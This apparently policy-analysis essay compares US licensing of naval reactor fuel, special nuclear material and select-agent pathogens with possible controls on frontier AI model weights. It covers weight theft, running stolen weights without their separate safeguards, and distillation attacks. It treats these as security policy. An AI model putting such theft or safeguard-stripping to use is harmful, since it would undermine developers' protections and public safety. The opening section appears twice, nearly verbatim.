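# Licensing private firms to hold nuclear material, naval reactors and dangerous pathogens: lessons for frontier AI

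## Frontier model weights and three hazardous assets that private firms hold

Governments let private firms hold some materials that could kill thousands of people. In the United States, companies own enriched uranium, build the reactors that drive submarines and keep cultures of the anthrax bacterium. The government sets conditions on who may come near the material, who may inspect it and, for nuclear material, who pays if something goes wrong. Since 2023 lawmakers and researchers have asked whether similar conditions should bind frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The asset in this case is the model's weights, the set of numbers that makes it up.

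### What weights are and who has them

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that training produces. The developer starts with arbitrary values, runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and adjusts the numbers little by little until the model predicts well. The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect the resulting file from theft. It focused on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model, including data, computing power and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

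A thief avoids all of that expense. According to RAND, the thief needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word pieces), or about 750 words, and a thief might work out the architecture from the file itself. The copy is identical to the original, so it performs just as well. The owner still has the original and may never notice the theft, and cannot get the copy back once it is on the internet. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two: a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

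In one respect a stolen copy is more dangerous than the model the public uses, because some safeguards are separate from the weights, and a thief who runs the weights on their own machines can leave them off. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes them as configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it.

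Frontier model weight files can reach terabytes, and RAND assumed that their size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. But AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that copying such a file is trivial for someone with unthrottled access. I think both are right, because size slows an outsider who must move the file through a monitored connection but does little against an insider who can reach the storage directly.

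## Frontier model weights and three hazardous assets that private firms hold

Governments let private firms hold some materials that could kill thousands of people. In the United States, companies own enriched uranium, build submarine reactors and keep cultures of the anthrax bacterium. The conditions they must meet cover who may have access to the material, who may inspect it and, for nuclear material, who pays if something goes wrong. Since 2023 lawmakers and researchers have asked whether similar conditions should bind frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The asset in question is the model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

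### What weights are and who has them

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in that function that training produces. The developer starts with arbitrary values, runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts well, and saves them as a file. The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect that file from theft. It focused on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model, including the data, computing power and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

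A thief skips that expense and, by RAND's account, also needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and four tokens make about three words). A thief might work out the architecture from the file itself. The copy matches the original bit for bit, so it performs as well. The owner still has the original, so may never notice the theft, and cannot recall a copy that has spread online. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

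In one respect, a stolen copy is more dangerous than the model the public uses, because some safeguards are separate from the weights and a thief can run the model without them. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the two as configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

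Model weight files reach terabytes, and RAND assumed that their size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. But AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying such a file is trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Size therefore does little to stop an insider who can reach the storage directly, though it slows an outsider who must transfer the file over a monitored connection. RAND recommends giving few people access to the weights, since most staff who use a model never need to read the whole file and a developer can give them an interface that resists copying.

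RAND also drew up a scale of five security levels, from protection against hobby hackers to protection against the most capable state espionage services. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3, which is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays the report and Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This objection casts more doubt on the exact level than on the general picture, since Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 put state attackers with previously unknown exploits outside the scope of its safeguards.

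OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the weights of the strongest US models at the end of 2026, but other companies also have copies on their machines. Running a model means loading its weights, so a developer that sells through another firm's cloud service has weights in that firm's data centres. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Amazon has long offered Anthropic's Claude, Google has long offered Claude and its own Gemini, and Microsoft has long offered OpenAI's models. The news site The Next Web reports that OpenAI may now serve customers on any cloud, and Amazon has added OpenAI's models to the marketplace that carries Claude.

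Developers also keep models that customers never see, such as Anthropic's "Model 2", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, post the weights for anyone to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have adopted this practice and that researchers say it is narrowing the gap with the United States. Guarding one copy of a published model is pointless, so conditions on possession can only matter for weights that developers have not published.

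### Three hazardous assets

The US Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers run on compact nuclear reactors that need little or no new fuel for decades. To make that possible, the Navy uses uranium that is more than 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with less than 1 per cent in natural uranium. A thief with enough naval fuel could skip enrichment, the hardest step in making a uranium bomb. A reactor accident in port could spread radioactive material over a populated area, and a stolen design would help a rival navy. BWX Technologies makes the reactors and their fuel at sites that include plants in Virginia and Tennessee. Two private shipbuilders, General Dynamics Electric Boat and Huntington Ingalls Industries, install them. All three companies do this work only for the US government.

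Commercial nuclear fuel falls under the legal class of special nuclear material, which covers plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Fuel for ordinary power stations usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, too little for a bomb, though a state that stole it would find most of the enrichment work already done. The more immediate danger is to workers, because enough material in one place can accidentally start a chain reaction and give off a lethal burst of radiation. The US regulations, in the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material*, define a critical mass for safety purposes as more than 700 grams of uranium-235, 520 grams of uranium-233 or 450 grams of plutonium. The uranium-235 figure rises to 1,500 grams if none of the uranium is above 4 per cent enrichment, and every figure halves where graphite, heavy water or beryllium might be present in bulk. Westinghouse,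 Framatome and Global Nuclear Fuel manufacture the fuel in the United States, and Urenco enriches uranium in New Mexico. Their customers are mostly other businesses, such as the electricity companies that use the fuel in their reactors.

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government lists because they could severely threaten people, animals, plants, or animal or plant products. They include the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola virus and ricin. Two federal agencies jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which had 67 entries on its list in 2020. Unlike uranium, a contagious agent can spread from host to host, so even a small release can grow. In 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations, of which 17 per cent were commercial and 5 per cent private, or about 50 between them. Universities made up 36 per cent and laboratories at various levels of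 government 42 per cent. Companies use the agents to develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests for the government or the market.

### Contract, licence and registration

Naval reactors are handled under contract operation, in which the government owns the reactor and its uranium and a contract authorises a firm to handle them. In the fullest form, known as government-owned, contractor-operated, the government also owns the site, as it does at the laboratories that design naval reactors. At the fuel plants, BWX Technologies owns the buildings and needs a licence to work in them, but the government still owns the uranium.

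A licence is conditional, revocable government permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Under the nuclear regulations, no person may "receive title to, own, acquire, deliver, receive, possess, use, or transfer" special nuclear material without one. "Person" includes corporations, universities, US states and foreign governments. A firm licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can own the material outright. Congress reserved all fissionable material for the government in 1946 and began to admit private firms in 1954.

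Firms also own the select agents they hold, but they must register their laboratories. The programme can refuse or revoke registration, and every person who will have access to the agents needs separate approval. Registration differs from a nuclear licence mainly in that the same rules apply to every registered laboratory, whereas a licence for a fuel plant contains terms written for that plant.

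The government's powers differ across the three assets, though all are called "state-controlled". It can order its own uranium moved. It can withdraw a fuel company's permission to hold material, but must then deal with the material's owner. It can remove a laboratory from the register, after which the laboratory must destroy or transfer its cultures. Model weights do not fully fit any of these cases. Their developers made them with private money, own them, and need no federal permission to keep or copy them, since federal control at the end of 2026 applies to the release of certain models.

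### Who may touch, who may look, who pays

The government screens the people and companies that handle these assets. A security clearance is a government decision, after an investigation, that a person may have access to classified information. A facility clearance is the equivalent decision about a company, and it takes into account whether foreigners own or control the company. Naval reactor work requires both. People who need access to select agents undergo a narrower check called a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches databases for disqualifying facts such as a felony conviction.

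Inspection rights range from occasional visits to a resident inspector, a government employee permanently stationed at a private site. At nuclear plants, inspectors also examine the firm's material accounting, its running measurement of what enters, leaves and remains. The inventory difference is the amount that should be present according to the firm's records minus the amount staff measure. A large difference may be the first sign of theft, or only the result of a bad measurement.

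Under ordinary liability rules, the victims of an accident sue the firm and can collect no more than it has, which leaves them short after a catastrophe. The prospect of unlimited claims can also keep firms and insurers out of an industry. In the nuclear field, the government has therefore offered indemnity, a promise to pay claims that would otherwise fall on the firm. The select agent rules include no such promise.

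### Counting, copying, substitutes and hazard classes

How far these lessons apply to model weights depends on what kind of asset weights are. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that effective controls have mostly applied to physical objects. Of the four, only encryption had no physical asset that a government could control. US export limits on encryption probably slowed its spread, but determined users got it anyway and American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors. Vermeer warns that the nuclear model will be of limited use for AI unless somebody finds a comparable physical asset.

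The distinction between physical and digital assets is a little coarse here, because pathogens are physical but multiply. Splitting the distinction into four properties helps.

Regulators can track uranium by weight, but they cannot usefully count bacteria, because a trace too small for anyone to notice its loss is enough to grow a new culture. They count other things instead. The first annual report on the select agent programme, which the CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) announced, gave the numbers of registered organisations, personal risk assessments and inspections. A frontier developer could list every authorised copy of its weights and every machine that holds one, but the list would not reveal unauthorised copies.

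Copying makes the counting problem worse. A theft of five kilograms of plutonium leaves the inventory five kilograms short, but a thief can copy weights with one command and leave the original in place. A stolen pathogen can also be multiplied, though growing it takes skill, equipment and some days. The thief still needs computers to run a frontier model at any scale, and because computers are physical, they are one candidate for the asset that Vermeer has in mind.

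Control over an asset is worth little if a rival can get a substitute elsewhere. Nothing replaces fissile material in a bomb, but many select agents occur in nature. One substitute for a frontier model's weights is a comparable model trained from scratch, which takes less and less computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, matching a model's performance two years later takes an eighth of the computing power. The methods are harder to guard than weights because they are in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation.

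The other substitute is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. The developer doesn't have to enter the building where the stronger model's weights are kept. US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). AI Frontiers describes distillation as only a partial reconstruction, so the weights themselves are still more valuable to a thief.

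Hazard classes, finally, let a government fit the burden to the danger. The nuclear regulations sort material into three categories by the mass of the fissile isotope and the degree of enrichment:

| Category | Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | Uranium-233 or plutonium | Uranium-235, enriched to at least 10% but under 20% | Uranium-235, enriched to under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5,000 g or more | 2,000 g or more | – | – |
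| II | over 1,000 g | over 500 g | 10,000 g or more | – |
| III | over 15 g | over 15 g | over 1,000 g | 10,000 g or more |

A formula determines whether a mixture of materials falls into Category I, the top category. It adds the grams of uranium-235 (enriched to 20 per cent or more) to 2.5 times the combined grams of uranium-233 and plutonium. A site with 3,000 grams of such uranium-235 and 1,000 grams of plutonium scores 5,500 and falls into Category I, although neither amount would qualify alone. Ordinary power-station fuel never rises above Category III, regardless of quantity. The select agent list is divided more simply, with the most dangerous entries in Tier 1. In 2024, 52 per cent of registered organisations were registered for at least one Tier 1 entry.

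Regulators can set thresholds for nuclear material by weight, but a model's file size is a poor guide to what it can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 pose different risks to the public although they are the same underlying model. Regulators therefore have to test a model's capabilities after training, when the weights already exist. In 2024, RAND called the assessment of large-scale risk from models a nascent field. The US government has since set a threshold based on cyber capability, which it keeps classified.

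## 1946 to 1964: from state monopoly to licences for private firms

The United States began with a government monopoly on owning fissionable material. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, title to all such material in the country and any produced later. The Commission also became sole owner of the plants that could make enough of it for a bomb. Anyone who lost material this way could claim compensation, but this was rarely an issue because the government had paid for practically all of it during the war.

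### Public plants, private operators and secret data

Companies still did much of the work. Du Pont had built and run the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium for the first bombs, and General Electric took over from it in 1946. Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The Act allowed such contracts as long as the plants and the material stayed public property, so the government-owned, contractor-operated model continued after the war and still shapes the rules. According to the eCFR, a firm under direct contract to the Energy Department needs no licence for special nuclear material that it handles at a government site, while making weapons, or while running a reactor aboard a government vessel.

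The Act also gave the Commission control over information. The first draft had a section on disseminating information, but Congress rewrote it to restrict information after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had passed on atomic secrets. The maximum penalty for disclosing information with intent to injure the United States was death. The section created a legal class called Restricted Data, which today covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leave the class only when the government declassifies them.

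Unlike most government information, which is open until an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until an official releases it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, point out that this holds even for a student who works something out alone. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public sources to design a bomb on paper in 1976. The government then classified his work. To convict someone of disclosure, prosecutors must show that the person intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe that the data would help to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

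The government tried this in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that combining the information made it dangerous, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction that lasted about six months. The injunction bound only one magazine and could not stop others from repeating the work. After other people published much the same information that September, the government dropped the case and the magazine printed the article. No higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is compatible with free speech, so its legal status is still uncertain. Zhang and Henderson think the doctrine might nevertheless cover the weights of a model that contains such data.

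### Permission to hold, then permission to own

The state monopoly made most sense while no other country had the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and in December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that "the fearful engines of atomic might are not ours alone." By then Britain had started building a nuclear power station. An American company that wanted to build one could not own the reactor or the fuel, or read most of the relevant research.

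Congress rewrote the Act in August 1954. Firms could now build and own reactors under licence and hold the fuel, which the new law called special nuclear material. The Commission kept title to the fuel and leased it to them. Firms could also apply for permits to see Restricted Data relevant to their business, once their staff had clearances. Many still hesitated to build reactors, partly because they feared accident claims, which Congress addressed in 1957.

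The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 Act as a model for AI because it opened the technology to business under a single federal regulator. But that regulator also had to promote nuclear power, and critics came to doubt that it could do both. Congress abolished it in 1974, twenty years after the Act. Licensing went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while weapons and research went to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

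In August 1964, President Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which ended government title to the fuel and let firms own it. The Act gave power companies until mid-1973 to buy out their leases and had the Commission enrich customers' own uranium for a fee.

Ownership of this kind gives the owner limited rights. A general licence now allows anyone in the United States to hold title to any quantity of special nuclear material without applying. Taking delivery of even a small amount, however, normally requires a specific licence, which the NRC issues to a named holder. A bank can accept a company's uranium as security for a loan, but if the company defaults, the bank cannot collect the uranium without its own licence. The 1954 Act also reserved for the government a right of recapture over all the material, whoever owns it.

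Each of these laws relaxed an existing state monopoly, so a firm that was refused a licence lost no right it already had. A licensing law for model weights would instead have to take away a freedom that frontier developers and their investors already rely on.

### What an applicant must show

Two private plants in the United States hold uranium that could be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Nuclear Fuel Services, in Erwin, Tennessee, prepares fuel material for naval reactors, and the BWXT plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, makes it into reactor cores. BWX Technologies owns both plants, so the exemption for contractors at government sites does not cover them. Each is licensed under Part 70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 70) to hold a Category I quantity, the top hazard class.

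A company applying for a licence gives the names, addresses and citizenship of its principal officers and tells the NRC what it knows about any foreign ownership or control. It also states what it wants to do, where and for how long, and exactly what material it will use, including the chemical form and the mix of isotopes. Before granting a licence, the NRC must find that the applicant and its staff have the training and experience for that particular purpose. The NRC can also ask for proof that the company is financially sound.

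Next comes safety. The company has to work through every credible accident at the plant, from a leaking pipe to an earthquake, and estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The limits are in rem, a unit of radiation dose (people in the United States receive about 0.6 rem a year on average from all sources):

| Dose from a single accident | To a worker | To someone outside the controlled area | The accident must be |
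|---|---|---|---|
| High consequence | 100 rem or more | 25 rem or more | highly unlikely |
| Intermediate consequence | 25 rem or more | 5 rem or more | unlikely |

The company may also meet the rule by reducing the consequences below the limit. Part 70 attaches no probabilities to "unlikely" and "highly unlikely". The applicant proposes its own definitions, and the NRC reviews them with the rest of the analysis. This lets one rule fit very different plants, though much then depends on whether the reviewers know enough to challenge the company's figures. New processes must also follow the double contingency principle, which requires that at least two unlikely and independent things go wrong at the same time before an accidental chain reaction is possible.

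A plant of this kind also needs an emergency plan, unless the company can show that no release would give anyone off the site more than 1 rem. Under the plan, the company must alert the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency. It must also hold an exercise every two years and keep the scenario from most participants.

Security requirements are stricter for material that is more useful for making a bomb. Holders of more than one "effective kilogram" must run a material accounting programme. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the effective weight is the actual weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. One effective kilogram is 1.16 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent (1.16 × 0.93²), or 400 kilograms enriched to 5 per cent. Category I applicants also submit a physical security plan, a contingency plan for theft and sabotage, and a list of jobs that give someone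 a chance to steal material.

The company must also set aside money to clean up the site when it closes. It can pay into a trust that it does not control, buy a surety bond or insurance, or, if its finances are strong enough, give a guarantee. It must update its estimate of the cleanup cost at least every three years. If a cleanup fund drops below 75 per cent of that estimate, the company has 30 days to refill it.

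An applicant planning a plant that processes uranium or makes fuel must send the NRC an environmental report at least nine months before construction begins. The NRC can refuse a licence if construction starts before the environmental review is over. Even if an applicant meets every specific requirement, the NRC may not issue a licence that would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety.

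### Changing a licence, and losing one

The company may hold and use the material only at the places and for the purposes named in the licence. It may not use the material to make any part of a weapon, and before sending any to another firm it must check that the other firm's licence covers that type and quantity. It must tell the NRC at once if it files for bankruptcy or if someone files a bankruptcy petition against it. A change of control requires the NRC's written consent, so a buyer of the company does not automatically acquire the licence.

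Companies can make some changes to a plant without NRC approval. These changes may not create the possibility of a new type of serious accident, remove a safety feature without an equivalent replacement, or introduce a technology the company has no experience with. Companies can also strengthen a security plan without approval, but not weaken it. Changes beyond these limits require a licence amendment, which the NRC judges by the same criteria as a new application. This is workable for fuel plants because their processes change slowly, but a company that trains a new kind of model every few months would constantly be applying for amendments.

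The NRC can also change a licence's terms. To make an existing plant add equipment or procedures, it normally has to show a substantial gain in protection that justifies the cost. It need not justify the cost if the change is necessary for adequate protection, and it may redefine what counts as adequate.

The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence for reasons that include a false statement in the application, a breach of the rules, or a newly discovered fact that would have justified refusing the licence. It must usually warn the company in writing first and give it a chance to comply, but it can skip the warning if the breach was wilful or if public health, safety or interest requires faster action. Once it suspends or revokes a licence, it can retake the material immediately, and in extreme cases it can do so before any proceedings. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the NRC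 can also enter a plant and order it to operate, with compensation for damage. A company still has its duties after its licence expires, because the licence continues to cover the material until the NRC ends it in writing.

Formally revoking a licence is a drastic step against the only suppliers of naval fuel, and the NRC can use milder measures. In October 2009 a chemical reaction at Nuclear Fuel Services gave off unexpected heat and toxic gas. The company kept its licence throughout, but it shut down several production lines and agreed in writing in January 2010 to restart them only with the NRC's approval.

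### Clearing people, companies and handlers

The 1946 Act barred anyone from Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty". Three parts of the same title of the regulations now set out the system for licensed firms. Part 25 covers individuals. An L clearance gives access to Restricted Data at the lowest level, Confidential, and to other classified information up to Secret. Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data require a Q clearance, which follows a deeper investigation. Holders of either clearance may see only the information they need for their job.

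Under Part 95, a company that wants to keep classified material on its premises needs a facility clearance. To get one, it must have secure storage, cleared senior managers and no unacceptable foreign ownership, control or influence. Foreign involvement is unacceptable if it gives a foreign interest the power to steer the company in a way that could expose secrets, even if that power has never been used. The company can sometimes fix this, for instance by transferring the foreign owner's voting rights to cleared US citizens.

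Foreign ownership therefore does not always rule out a licence. Under Part 70, foreign control automatically disqualifies only the corporation that took over the government's enrichment plants, or its successor. For all other applicants, the NRC considers foreign control under the general security test. Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, holds an NRC licence for its enrichment plant.

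Part 11, which dates from 1980, covers people who handle the material. A worker in a storage vault may be able to carry out a significant amount of uranium without ever reading a secret document. At plants with Category I material, a U authorisation is required for jobs in which someone could steal or divert the material, or commit dangerous sabotage. This includes supervisors who could order or pressure others to do these things. Other jobs with unescorted access to protected areas require the lesser R authorisation. The investigations for U and R broadly match those for Q and L.

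### The Oppenheimer hearing

The clearance system's best-known case, that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, came in the same year as the 1954 Act. Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos during the war and afterwards chaired the Commission's scientific advisory committee, which advised in October 1949 against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead with one a few months later. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the next month.

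Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist friends and relatives, and a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. The Commission had known nearly all of this when it confirmed his clearance in 1947, but it now added a charge that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority gave his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one of its reasons. The Commission upheld the result by four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

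The Commission's majority said that it did not hold Oppenheimer's advice against him and relied on his associations and what it called defects of character. That explanation is doubtful, because the old facts had not changed since 1947, while his views had made him powerful enemies, including the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss. The procedure was also one-sided, since the FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and the Commission's attorney could use files that the defence could not see. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules. A clearance gives the state a veto over who may work in a field, and in this case officials used it, at least in part, against a scientist whose policy advice they disliked.

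### Surplus plutonium for reactor firms

The government is now trying to let private firms hold plutonium from its weapons programme as well. The surplus is more than 50 tonnes, according to *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* (Clarke, 2026). The government had planned to dilute much of this and bury it in New Mexico, where the first material arrived in 2022. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to halt the burials, except where it has legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer the plutonium to industry as reactor fuel.

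The offer followed on 21 October 2025. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025) puts the amount at 19.7 tonnes, including 15.3 tonnes of oxide, and notes that the Department may still send some of it for burial. The full 19.7 tonnes is nearly 10,000 times the Category I threshold for plutonium. Members of Congress estimated in a letter that 20 tonnes would make about 2,000 bombs (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

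The Department expected to begin naming recipients by the end of 2025 (Gardner, *US to announce recipients of plutonium for reactors by year-end*, Reuters), but a spokesperson told S&P Global that it chose them in April 2026. The five are Oklo, Exodys Energy, SHINE Technologies, Standard Nuclear and Flibe Energy. Talks with them began on 27 May. Private plants made plutonium fuel under licence as late as the 1970s, but Nilsen, reporting for CNN, describes this as the first time private companies could get weapons-grade plutonium.

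Under the Department of Energy's (2026) announced terms, the firms will pay to design, build, run and eventually dismantle any processing plant, and must submit plans for safety, security and safeguards. The Department calls the plant "DOE-authorized" and promises independent oversight, but its announcement does not mention an NRC licence. The NRC's Part 70 rules require a commercial plutonium fuel plant to get approval twice, for the design of its main structures before construction and again before it operates, whereas a contractor working for the Department at a government site can be exempt. If the Department authorised these plants alone, it would both promote and regulate the business, roles that Congress separated in 1974. Energy Secretary Chris Wright used to sit on Oklo's board, though Clarke reports that he sold his shares before taking office.

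The Department argues that it can turn a costly waste problem into fuel and attract private money. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, warned that the policy could encourage countries without nuclear weapons to develop technology useful for making them, and would leave new radioactive waste to manage. The economics are also doubtful. An earlier plutonium fuel plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina failed after the government had spent about $7 billion, according to a press release by three environmental and watchdog groups, reproduced in *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (nuclear-news, 2026). The Department decided in March 2026 to restart another processing line at the site to support the new programme.

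ExchangeMonitor's *Groups demand NEPA review of plan to provide surplus plutonium* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the groups demanded a public environmental review, gave the Department 30 days to reply and said they might otherwise sue. By early December the Department had not announced a final agreement with any of the five firms.

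## Since 1948: private shipyards and factories under the Naval Reactors office

Congress separated the promotion of civilian nuclear power from its regulation in 1974, but left naval propulsion to one office, Naval Reactors, that does both. It controls private firms mainly through contracts. Its founder, Hyman Rickover, took charge of the Navy's reactor project in 1948 and soon held a second post at the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could make a request as a naval officer and approve it as a Commission official. Westinghouse and General Electric ran the Commission's two naval reactor laboratories. Electric Boat built the first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, which went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955.

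### One director for two departments

Rickover ran the office for 34 years, and much of its authority rested on him personally. When he left, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve what he had built (Reagan Library, 1982). Under the order, one director heads the programme in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The director may be a civilian or an officer but must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. The term is eight years, and neither department can shorten or extend it without the other's consent.

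The director's duties include research, design, purchasing, inspection, refuelling and final disposal, as well as "prescribing and enforcing" safety standards. The director reports to the head of the Navy and to the Energy Department, and can go directly to the Secretary of the Navy or the Secretary of Energy. Congress has since given the order the force of law, most recently in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

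Because the director's term is long, whoever approves a design is more likely to still be in office when its faults appear. But a director can leave early, as Admiral John Richardson did in 2015, after less than three years, to lead the Navy.

The government owns the reactor designs, the fuel and the two laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady. Fluor Marine Propulsion has run both under contract since 2018. The laboratories design the reactors and write the procedures for operating them. BWX Technologies (BWXT) makes the reactor cores and heavy components. Electric Boat in Connecticut and Huntington Ingalls' Newport News yard in Virginia install them, and Newport News also builds and refuels aircraft carriers. The shipyards, unlike BWXT's fuel plants, need no NRC licence for this work.

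NASA (2003) found that the firms running the office's laboratories and buying its components received their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses. They gained nothing by finishing early or spending less. Suppliers of key components typically worked at a fixed price, so they had more reason to want a doubtful part accepted. The government also indemnifies naval contractors against nuclear claims.

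### A supplier asks for an exception

Suppose a valve maker finds that a batch of valve bodies is slightly thinner than the specification allows and wants to deliver them anyway. It makes its case to the contractor that ordered them. According to NASA, the contractor's engineers must form their own recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept. If any of them object, the recommendation must record the objection and explain why the others overruled it.

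At headquarters, the engineer responsible for that component asks colleagues for comments, then writes a reply granting or refusing the request. The reply circulates to every section with a stake in it. For a valve, these might include materials, fluid systems, reactor safety and the project officer for the ship. Each reviewer must be satisfied that the thinner valve is acceptable in their own field and that the decision as a whole is sound. The director gets a copy on pink paper at the same time and can put the letter on hold. If the engineers and their section heads cannot agree, those who object write a dissent and the director decides.

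The safety section has no veto in this process. The office wants every engineer to be responsible for safety, and fears that engineers would be less careful if a separate department took on that responsibility. The project officer, who manages cost and schedule, cannot overrule the technical sections. Staff handle all of this by letter because the office does not accept email as a record of a decision.

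Naval Reactors also keeps its own staff at the private sites. In 2003 it had between 6 and 20 people at each shipyard and about 70 at each laboratory. Headquarters decides what to do about the thin valve, but its staff at a shipyard can stop unsafe work on the spot. They turn up unannounced on any of the three daily shifts. For lesser faults they write a deficiency report, and the manager responsible must reply with a plan to fix the problem.

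The office's representatives have even more power when a shipyard tests a new reactor. One of them joins a group with the shipyard, the ship's crew and the laboratory that designed the plant. The group's decisions must be unanimous, and any member can halt a test. If the shipyard had fitted the thin valve without permission, the representative could hold up the whole test programme. The director must personally authorise the reactor's first start-up.

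The office had a smaller presence at its critical suppliers, which numbered 30 to 35 in 2003. It relied on inspectors from the Defense Contract Management Agency, the Pentagon's contract supervisor, and it picked each inspector and gave them their technical instructions. The inspectors watched critical manufacturing steps, but much of the proof that a part was sound still came from the supplier's own test records.

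### NASA compares the Navy with the Space Shuttle

NASA began comparing itself with the Navy in August 2002 because the Navy also ran dangerous machines with crews aboard. NASA (2002) covered submarine safety in general, and the volume on Naval Reactors followed in July 2003. Between the two reports, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

Naval Reactors set requirements that engineers could meet and allowed very few exceptions, whereas NASA set goals that it knew some designs would miss. The shuttle's programme manager signed a waiver for each shortfall. A shuttle manager could also overrule the safety and engineering directors, who then had to appeal to someone higher up. Naval Reactors had built a three-hour seminar around NASA's *Challenger* disaster of 1986 to teach its engineers to seek out dissent. NASA managers attended the 143rd session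 in May 2003.

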